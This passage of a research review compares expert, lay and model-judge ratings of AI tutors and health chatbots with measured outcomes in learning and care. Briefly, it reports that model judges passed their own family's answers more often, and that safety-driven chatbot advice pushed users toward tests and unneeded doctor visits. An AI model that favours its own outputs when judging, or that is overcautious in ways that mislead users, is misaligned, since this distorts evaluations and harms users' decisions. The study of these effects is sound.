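In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 raters with teaching experience compare a human tutor with an AI tutor on 210 mathematics word problems. The raters were not told that either tutor might be a machine. They favoured the AI tutor on empathy, scaffolding and conciseness. They also favoured it on engagement, but by a margin that could be due to chance. Agreement among the raters was low.

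The result for conciseness is odd, because the AI tutor's conversation was longer than the human tutor's in 135 cases and shorter in only 68. But the raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, so unlike a pupil, they could not have known its full length.

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, gave 30 teachers with experience of primary mathematics a set of sliders that made an AI tutor hint, explain or ask questions more often. Afterwards, 22 of the 30 preferred the conversation they had steered to one with the sliders off. But they had adjusted the sliders until they were satisfied, so this result mainly shows that the controls worked. It is weak evidence about which kind of help teachers think is best.

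A language model played the pupil in both studies. In the evaluation of Google's tutoring model described in *LearnLM* (2024), teaching experts played the learners, and the developers call these experts imperfect proxies for students.

### Teachers and students judging the same help

No published study appears to have asked mathematics teachers and their pupils to rate the same AI tutor's replies. The nearest evidence in mathematics is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which studied preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Fifty-one expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems by different AI tutors. Separately, students learning from the AI tutors could dispute the answer to a practice problem. In mathematics, the AI tutors whose problems the experts preferred tended to receive fewer disputes (a rank correlation of 0.71).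 This is encouraging, but the comparison covers at most 13 AI tutors and doesn't show whether experts and students agreed about individual problems. The experts were also judging whether the answers were accurate, so the correlation may simply reflect both groups noticing wrong answers.

The best direct comparison of student and expert ratings is in programming. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025), students on a course rated 139 AI hints they had received, and experts rated the same hints.

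| | Experts: high quality | Experts: low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Students: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Students: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

The experts and students agreed on 65% of the hints, which gives a kappa of only 0.26. The experts' verdicts were still somewhat informative, since students found 65% of the approved hints helpful, against 32% of the rejected ones. But a developer who relied on the experts would have counted 37 hints as successes that students found unhelpful. One reason was that a student's second hint sometimes added nothing to the first, which an expert judging a single hint could easily miss. Most of the hints that experts rejected but students found helpful were partly wrong, and students may have fixed their programs using the parts that were right.

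Teachers and students may also disagree about whether a reply gives away the answer. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), both groups found AI-written tips more helpful than tips by experts. The educators thought the AI tips gave away more of the answer, but the students saw little difference. Perhaps an educator who knows the answer recognises it in a tip that still leaves a student with work to do. If so, MRBench's label for whether a reply reveals the answer depends partly on who reads the reply.

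The evidence from language teaching is less clear. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) compares teachers' ratings of AI feedback on English essays with students' likes and dislikes. Teachers' ratings averaged 4.12 for feedback that students liked and 3.83 for feedback that students disliked, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .06).

Surveys show a clearer division over the kind of help people want. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 educators and 90 students about AI help with programming. The educators generally favoured indirect help, such as hints that leave the reasoning to the student, while the students were more likely to prefer direct help. These are general preferences, so a student who asks for direct help may still like a good hint.

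In a smaller study, *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025), six current or prospective teachers and seven learners tried the same programming tutor, which was designed to withhold solutions. The teachers rated its usefulness 4.00 out of 5 on average and the learners 3.43, but with so few people, one or two enthusiasts could reverse this difference. The learners were about 24 years old on average, although the tutor was meant for pupils aged 14 to 16.

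Teachers who watch students use a tutor may judge it more as the students do. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), which covers secondary schools and includes mathematics lessons, reports that students commonly felt overwhelmed by how much information and how many questions the AI's replies contained. Their teachers asked for shorter replies and a way to switch between "coach" and "explain". A rater who reads a single reply outside the classroom could give it credit for each of those questions.

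### Whether students act on good feedback

A tutor's reply can also be judged by what the student does after reading it. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 10,235 pieces of code that undergraduates submitted in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Although the subject was programming rather than school mathematics, the study used MRBench's eight dimensions. When a submission failed, one of two AI tutors gave the student feedback. A model judge labelled the feedback, then compared the student's next submission with the failed one to see which sentences of the feedback the student had acted on, and whether correctly. On a sample of 20 interactions, the judge's labels for teaching quality agreed only moderately with those of two people (kappas of 0.65 and 0.44).

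Students acted on more of the feedback when it had the desired labels, but on most dimensions they were not much more likely to apply it correctly. Revealing the answer was the only dimension on which students clearly did better with the undesired label. With the first tutor, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they acted on if it gave away the answer, and 50.9% if it did not. With the second tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, though by the published percentages it gave away the answer in only about 25 messages. Niousha and colleagues suspect that the students were copying. A company that judged tutors only by students' next submissions would therefore reward giving away answers, which teachers try to prevent.

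The students also rated 3,869 of the messages. Other things being equal, the odds of a "helpful" rating were about 40% higher when a message gave correct guidance and about 40% lower when it identified the mistake. Niousha and colleagues conclude that students want to know what to do next and get little from hearing only that they are wrong. Ratings had no clear relation to whether a message revealed the answer, so these students do not seem to have simply rewarded solutions.

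All these relations are weak. Measures of students' use of feedback and measures of its teaching quality fitted the students' ratings almost equally badly, although Niousha and colleagues argue that use is the better predictor. The analysis therefore leaves out most of what made students call a message helpful.

### The expert blind spot

Teachers make mistakes, so an evaluator can't assume the teacher is right when a teacher and a student disagree about a reply. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) cites a programming study in which students could ask an instructor for help if an AI hint fell short. The instructors' feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time, though instructors probably saw the harder cases.

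Teachers can also misjudge what pupils find difficult. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank 12 problems from easiest to hardest for their pupils. Some problems posed the same mathematics in different forms. In one story, Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90, and the pupil has to find the wage. A second version drops the story and asks about "some number", and a third gives only the equation, x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. The researchers compared the rankings with the results of two groups of high school pupils, 76 in one year and 171 the next.

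| Form of the algebra problem | Solved by first group | Solved by second group | Teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 59% | 60% | Second easiest |
| Words without a story | 54% | 48% | Hardest |
| Equation | 37% | 29% | Easiest |

The teachers expected the equation to be the easiest of the three, but pupils did 22 and 31 percentage points worse on it than on the story. Only eight of the 67 teachers consistently ranked equations as harder than problems in words. The teachers' mistake was specific to equations. They correctly expected algebra to be harder than arithmetic, and their full ranking correlated at 0.61 with the pupils' results.

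Pupils often solved the story problem by working backwards, subtracting $66 from $81.90 and dividing the remaining $15.90 by 6 to get $2.65. Both this method and trial-and-error worked about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols worked about half the time. The teachers' ranking matched the order of topics in their textbooks (0.87) better than it matched the pupils' results, so the teachers may have taken their view from the books.

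Later studies linked the mistake to expertise. *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) studied 105 teachers and found that high school teachers made worse predictions than elementary and middle school teachers. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study of 48 trainees, those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. According to Nathan (2004), teachers defended this view by calling symbols "familiar", "straightforward" and "pure".

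The result has limits. Working backwards is easy when the unknown appears only once, but it doesn't work on a problem like 5x + 6 = 2x + 18, which may well be easier to solve as an equation than as a word problem. Nathan and Koedinger also cite earlier research in which pupils did better on calculations than on word problems. The teachers were thinking of their own students, while the pupils tested all came from one urban high school.

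The teachers in these studies ranked problems, and nobody appears to have tested whether the same blind spot affects their ratings of AI replies, though it easily could. A teacher might prefer a reply that tells the pupil to start Ted's problem by writing an equation, which would steer the pupil away from the method more likely to work. The teacher might also do this knowingly, because the pupil has to learn equations eventually. A rating alone would not show whether the preference was deliberate or came from the blind spot.

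Hiring more specialised experts may not solve the problem. Nathan and Koedinger also asked 35 researchers in mathematics education to rank the problems by difficulty, and only 23% consistently ranked equations as harder than word problems. The pupils' marked work exposed the mistake by showing that they found equations harder.

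## Which judgments predict benefit to the user

Nathan and Koedinger compared teachers' opinions about which problems were hard with pupils' marks. If they had asked the pupils for their opinions instead of looking at their marks, they would have had no way to choose between the two groups' opinions.

Ratings of AI answers have the same limit. If dietitians prefer one answer about the cinnamon cereal and clients prefer another, recruiting more raters will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't show which answer is better. To settle that, researchers need to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on either group's opinion, such as the shopper's blood sugar three months later, whether a patient chooses the right level of care, or a pupil's mark on a later test.

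The choice of outcome can still favour one side. Dietitians measure things like blood sugar, but a client may care as much about the price of breakfast. It is reasonable to use the goal the user stated, which for the shopper was help with blood sugar.

### Two kinds of rating and a follow-up

To find out which judgments predict benefit, researchers need expert ratings, user ratings and an outcome for the same answers. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. The researchers, all at Google, randomly assigned 802 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a chatbot given minimal instructions or an agent that worked through set steps, such as gathering symptoms and listing questions for the doctor. Three primary care clinicians reviewed 272 of the conversations, and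 users completed a survey after 460.

The clinicians and users both favoured the structured agent over the basic chatbot. The clinicians found 67.2% of the agent's conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the chatbot's, and 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's. But the clinicians' and users' ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated, so the two groups might have disagreed about which conversations went well.

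Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and more than 90% of conversations passed on safety, leaving little variation in safety to correlate with users' ratings. They also tested the correlations against a threshold of 0.30, so they could have missed a real but weaker relation.

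Two weeks later, they asked users whether they had seen a doctor and how the visit had gone. Only 59 people replied and had seen a doctor. Of these, 78.3% of the agent's 46 users and 69.2% of the basic chatbot's 13 users said the visit matched what the AI had led them to expect. By the standard formula, a study would need about 360 people with a visit in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The follow-up therefore doesn't support clinicians' criteria over patients', or the reverse.

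Hospital records could provide a firmer outcome measure. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers built a chatbot into the appointment system of a public hospital in Sichuan and linked patients' use of it to their clinical records. They point out that safety rules make chatbots less likely to recommend medication, so patients may arrive favouring tests instead. A rater who reads one answer at a time could judge each one prudent and miss the overall tilt towards tests.

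### A diet chatbot

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, collected ratings first and outcomes afterwards. They started with a chatbot that reads a person's food diary and reports on calories and nutrients in pre-written sentences. They added two features based on language models. One reworded the sentences for variety, and the other offered counselling. For example, someone who wrote that they ate more because of stress would get some comfort, a more positive way to see the problem and a suggestion.

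The evidence for the rewording came from 20 lay crowd workers, who compared 11 pairs of messages. On average, about 65% preferred the reworded version and 72% found it more natural. In one pair, the rewording had swapped two numbers, so it gave the user's progress toward their protein goal as 40% instead of 60%. Four workers pointed out the discrepancy, but 70% of all the workers still preferred the reworded message.

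The counselling drew more on expertise, as Li and colleagues trained its model on replies that nutrition experts had written or checked for safety. They chose the model by reading its output and measuring how closely its wording matched such replies, but they report no dietitian ratings of the finished feature.

They then ran a seven-week randomised trial, which 81 people completed. The basic group (26 people) had the original chatbot, the second group (27) had the rewording, and the third (28) had both features. The researchers measured how far each person's intake was from the goals set by the diary app. The table shows how many percentage points closer to those goals each group came between the first week and the last, so a negative number means the group moved further away.

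| Group | Calories | Carbohydrates | Protein | Fat | Sodium | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot | 0.64 | 2.45 | 4.54 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| Rewording | 1.09 | −0.91 | 1.58 | −1.44 | −9.11 | −0.31 |
| Rewording and counselling | 3.28 | 6.34 | 1.42 | −0.97 | 7.49 | −3.16 |

The group with both features improved most on calories, carbohydrates and sodium, but only one of 18 tests (three pairs of groups compared on six measures) found a significant difference. In that test, the third group did better than the second on carbohydrates (P = .02), and chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests. The groups' moods did not differ significantly. People with counselling used the chatbot on more days than the basic group, but the chatbot had also offered them counselling every Friday.

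Neither expert nor lay criteria clearly predicted benefit in this trial. The crowd workers' preference for the rewording did not predict a better diet, a better mood or more use, and experts' approval of the training material did not lead to clearly useful counselling. But with fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The model was also small and dated from 2024, and the chatbot lost access to the food diaries for several days.

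Users wanted the chatbot to recommend meals, but the researchers had ruled this out for safety reasons, so users could not test one of their own main criteria. Users cared about safety too. One objected to a counselling message that described snacking as a way to "fuel your body", because it could encourage unhealthy habits, and a dietitian might well have made the same objection.

### Deciding where to go for care

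Researchers can check medical decisions straight away, which is an advantage over diets as an outcome. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 laypeople in Germany each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

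Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after.

Systems tested alone tend to do better than this. A review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), reports accuracy of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models working alone and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The people who had read ChatGPT's advice were less accurate than the weakest model result in the review, although the studies used different cases. Ada can be compared on the trial's own cases. It solved 19 of the 27 (70%) by itself, so the people it advised did not get the full benefit of its accuracy.

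The totals hide what ChatGPT's advice did. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices by the level of care each case needed.

| Care needed | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.2 | 90.9 | 63.6 | 81.8 |
| Doctor | 83.8 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Home | 16.3 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 36.9 |

Most people were already too cautious about minor problems, and ChatGPT made them more so. Judging from the percentages, about eight more people chose correctly in the cases that needed emergency care or a doctor, and ten fewer did in the cases that needed only home treatment. The improvement in emergencies could be due to chance, since only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

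A clinician grading ChatGPT's replies could easily miss this effect, because a reply that lists the serious possibilities and recommends seeing a doctor would score well for safety and completeness on most scales. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used either ChatGPT or Ada. Some felt overwhelmed by long or conflicting lists of diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly because they could not make sense of the lists. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst explanations first. Others liked Ada's estimates of how many people with the same symptoms had each condition, and complained that ChatGPT gave none.

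The trial gives some support to both expert and lay criteria. Deciding which choice was correct presumably required medical knowledge, but the interviews suggest that wording and order, which lay users notice, affect whether people make that choice. The trial can't show how much presentation mattered, because Ada and ChatGPT also gave different advice. Participants also judged someone else's symptoms and read a finished reply to a question the researchers had written. People who type their own questions might leave out an important symptom, and neither this trial nor an expert grading only the reply would detect that.

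### Practising with an AI tutor

In schools, the outcome is usually a test, and its timing matters a great deal. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes, with GPT Base (an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4), or with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without the answer.

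*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils with textbooks averaged about 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 14 points (48%) but lowered exam scores by about 5 points (17%). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points (127%) and left exam scores almost unchanged.

Pupils who used textbooks had the lowest practice scores but did better in the exam than those who used GPT Base, so practice scores were a weak measure of learning. The students' next submissions in the Berkeley programming study had the same weakness. The pupils misjudged the tools too. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

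These results support the expert criterion that a tutor should not give away the answer, one of MRBench's eight dimensions. They don't isolate its effect, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, while GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying did more harm than these errors. When GPT Base often made logical errors on a practice problem, pupils got lower marks on that problem, but their marks on the matching exam problem were not clearly lower. Pupils' most common request to GPT Base was for the answer.

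The teachers' input prevented harm but produced no measurable gain over textbooks. Pupils' opinions might also have been enough to choose between the two AI tutors, since only GPT Tutor's users thought they had done better than they would have without it. But those opinions would have been a poor guide to whether the school needed an AI tutor.

### Feeling that one has learned

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard had found a similar mismatch in physics classes without AI (reported in the Harvard Gazette, 2019). They randomly assigned half of a class to a polished lecture and half to active learning, in which students work on the material themselves, then swapped the halves for the next class. Both formats covered the same content, and students took a 12-question multiple-choice test after each class. They scored higher after active learning but felt they had learned more from the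 lectures.

The probable reason is that students at first take the extra mental work as a sign that they are learning badly, as suggested by the results reported in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*. The same could happen with an AI tutor, where a clear worked solution feels better than a question the student has to struggle with.

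Not all students make this mistake. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later randomised trial, found that medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. It suggests that people who have already finished a degree may be better at judging their own learning, though the subject matter may also explain the difference. A company that asks students whether a tutor helped them should probably trust beginners' replies less than those of advanced students.

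The Harvard experiment is evidence against one lay criterion, the feeling of having learned, and in favor of a teaching method that experts recommend. It does not show that expert raters would have judged the two kinds of class more accurately, because nobody asked teachers to rate them.

### Messages that teachers approved

Teachers judged each message from an AI tutor in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave help and let them try again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat session to either a human tutor or LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor had to approve,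 edit or replace. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, and they approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of pupils who succeeded on each measure.

| Measure | Hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

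The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new unit. LearnLM's 66.2% has a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 61.1% to 71.2%, which overlaps with the human tutors' 55.8% to 65.4%. The interval for the difference is more informative, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. It runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM's sessions were better, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

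The trial gives mild support to expert criteria, since messages that met teachers' standards helped pupils at least as much as the teachers' own messages did. But the teachers also considered what pupils would tolerate. They adjusted the pace in 44.3% of their edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The effect of the edits is unknown because no pupils received the unedited drafts.

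The pupils' own ratings add little. Those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, and those with hints gave 3.6, but only 27 pupils answered the survey. The ratings also don't separate LearnLM's sessions from the human tutors', so they can't show whether pupils noticed a difference.

### Testing the criteria themselves

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to answers shaped by expert criteria or answers shaped by lay criteria. They assigned chatbot features, sources of advice, instructions or teaching methods, so the link to expert or lay criteria is an interpretation. Bastani and colleagues came closest, because teachers contributed to GPT Tutor, but no class had a tutor built to students' specifications.

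Researchers could directly test whose criteria help users more by giving one copy of a model the dietitians' criteria and another copy the clients', then randomly assigning people who want to control their blood sugar to one or the other. A third copy with both lists would show whether the two work better together. Blood tests after a few months would measure the outcome. The trial would have to be much larger than the diet chatbot trial, because two competent sets of advice may differ only slightly in their effects.

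Researchers could start more cheaply with records from finished trials. The LearnLM trial stored every message along with each pupil's later answers. Teachers and pupils could each write criteria and score the messages, and researchers could see whose scores better predicted success in the next unit. However, tutors adapt to the pupil. A struggling pupil probably gets more explanation and is also more likely to fail the next question, so high scores on a criterion that rewards explanation could be associated with worse results even if the explanations helped. Researchers could adjust for earlier marks, but not for everything the tutor had noticed about the pupil.

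## How closely experts agree with each other, and models with experts

In the interviews, two dietitians set different minimums for protein, and two teachers made opposite demands about the discriminant. Researchers who wanted to build a copy of a model around "the dietitians' criteria" would therefore first have to choose which dietitians to follow. Ten experts are too few to show how common such conflicts are, but much more data exist in medicine, where OpenAI had more than one physician grade each of tens of thousands of AI answers.

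### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians and released it in 2025. It is a set of health conversations with criteria for judging the AI's next answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, then divides the sum by the highest possible total.

*RubricRAG* reproduces the physicians' list of 14 criteria for one conversation, in which a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 10 points for telling her that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The same tip could both earn and lose points, because an answer gains 7 for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour but loses 10 for advising light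 abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, counted a median of 12 criteria per answer. Of all the criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. For these 34, OpenAI also collected grades from physicians, usually two for each case (one answer paired with one criterion).

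Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed those grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who graded at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, below the 0.60 that McHugh asks for.

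### Strict graders, hard criteria and everything else

If some physicians were simply stricter than others, a company could correct for it. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this by dividing the variation in grades into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician (some pass more answers than others) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are harder to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

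The 2.4% measures only how much physicians differ in overall leniency. Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 cases and each fails 23. They are equally strict, so they add nothing to the 2.4%, but if none of the cases they fail are the same, they disagree on 46. A low figure for physicians therefore doesn't show that one physician can replace another. It does mean that removing harsh or lenient graders does little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

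The paper attributes the remaining 81.8% to noise in the physicians' judgment, which overstates the disagreement. Its calculation has no separate term for the answer being graded, so the 81.8% also includes differences in quality between answers. If only one of two answers warns about heavy bleeding, both physicians may give it the higher grade, and the grades will vary even though the physicians agree. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that most of the variation in grades, about 60%, still comes from physicians grading the same case differently.

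Little predicted which cases the graders would disagree on. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. The best predictor was whether the user's question was complete and clear. Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases when the question had no uncertainty, compared with 28.0% when it lacked context or was ambiguously worded (odds ratio 2.55) and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself (odds ratio 1.01).

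Two physicians can easily agree that a good reply should admit when medicine has no settled answer. But if the cereal shopper doesn't mention whether they take insulin, physicians may fill that gap differently. One may assume they don't and pass the advice to cut carbohydrates, while another may fail it because of the risk to someone who does.

However, the effect is small, since the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The effect may also come partly from the criteria. Graders disagreed most (30.0%) on the criteria about seeking context, and incomplete questions are probably the ones those criteria apply to.

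Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so this can't be measured there, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians' answers don't always satisfy physicians' criteria either. *RubricRAG* scored physicians' answers to HealthBench questions against the physicians' criteria, and the answers earned an average of 37% of the available points. A small language model did the scoring, and the physicians may have written briefly to save time. Even so, a list of everything a good answer could contain is evidently a different standard from what a physician would write.

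### When no answer is correct

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) examined how experts scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Unlike medical questions, this task has almost no facts to judge the answers against. The experts scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) reproduce the individual scores of nine of these experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry.

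Without information about the expert, the model matched the expert's score exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Editing the model's weights to include facts about each expert's background usually improved accuracy. Surprisingly, adding the expert's own account of how they scored lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one.

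Lin and colleagues conclude that experts' judgment is partly tacit, so their written rules don't capture it. They add that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have been rationalising. The method could also explain the result, because weight editing was developed for correcting facts, and a stronger model that read the criteria might have used them better. Still, the conclusion fits the finding in *JudgmentBench* that lawyers' rankings changed when they switched from rubrics to preferences.

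Averaged over experts and rounds of editing, the model matched 36% of expert scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Unlike technical validity, which a reader can largely judge from the proposal, innovativeness depends on what else the expert has seen.

About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. They gave the same score 37.5% of the time and changed it by one point the rest of the time. The sample may have been as small as eight scores (3 of 8 is 37.5%), so the exact figure means little. But if experts often change their scores by a point, a model that differs from an expert by a point may be as close to the expert's first score as the expert's own second score is.

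### Models judging in place of experts

Expert disagreement limits how closely a model judge can agree with experts, since when two physicians contradict each other, it cannot agree with both. The model's agreement with experts is therefore best compared with the experts' agreement with one another.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' judgments with those of GPT-4, then a common choice of judge. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5, and picked the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to act as an expert in the field. Ten crowd workers per field then chose between the same pairs.

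| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 "as an expert", with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with ordinary instructions, with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with ordinary instructions, with crowd workers | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 was a weak substitute for either profession. Its explanations suggest that this was partly because it tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers that a client could absorb. One psychologist preferred a short reply partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and worry about every extra symptom on a list. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful.

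GPT-4 agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune models on lay people's preferences. The evidence is limited. GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if the researchers had compared it with each group's overall choice on the 25 questions. In that case, acting as an expert raised GPT-4's agreement by one question per field, and it agreed with the crowd workers on four or five more questions than with the experts.

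Newer model judges do much better on questions with a definite answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used flashcards that German medical students study for their state examination. Five models filled in the missing words, and ten physicians and nine model judges, who could all see the flashcard's answer, marked each response as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.694. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at 0.709, so the model matched the panel almost as closely as one of its members did. The other eight judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616.

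The model judges differed from the physicians in two ways. Five of the models had also written answers, and four of these five passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A company that used its own model to compare itself with competitors could therefore gain a large, undeserved lead. The physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and the typical physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

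In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the automated grader agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. Three physicians who had not written the criteria applied them to 159 answers. The grader agreed with their majority at a kappa of 0.861, while each physician agreed with a reference built from the other two at an average of 0.810. Similarly, in the emotional-support study, the model judges matched the experts' average more closely than the lay raters' average did.

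### The right judge for each task

An average can hide how much a judge's quality varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) the scoring rubrics from published medical studies and compared the models' scores with the physicians'.

| Task | Physicians' agreement with one another | Best model's agreement with physicians | Best model |
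|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% | Claude |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% | Claude |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% | Gemini |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% | GPT-5 |
| Decisions about treatment and next steps | 95% | 84% | Claude |

The best model matched the physicians on three tasks and fell short on two. But this comparison overstates how well a model would do in practice, because the best model was identified from the results, and a hospital would have to pick its judge before knowing them. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them 28% to 30% of the time. No model consistently scored lower than the physicians. Claude's average score was 17 percentage points below theirs on the published puzzles but 4 points above on the emergency cases, so no single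 correction would bring its scores in line with theirs.

Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On the landmark cases, training on two cases with 93 scored answers raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. On three of the five tasks, its agreement with physicians equalled or exceeded their agreement with one another. Showing the untrained model some scored examples did not help consistently. The trained model learns the standard of one panel, including its leniency. Buckley and colleagues see this as useful because researchers could replace a panel of generalists with specialists and check whether a study's conclusion still holds.

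The choice of panel also affects how good a model judge appears. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians independently judged the same 82,500 cases, deciding in each whether an AI answer to a Chinese medical question met a criterion. The paper's model judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". By the same measure, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's original grader for HealthBench, scored 0.709, which is within the range for physicians compared with one another.

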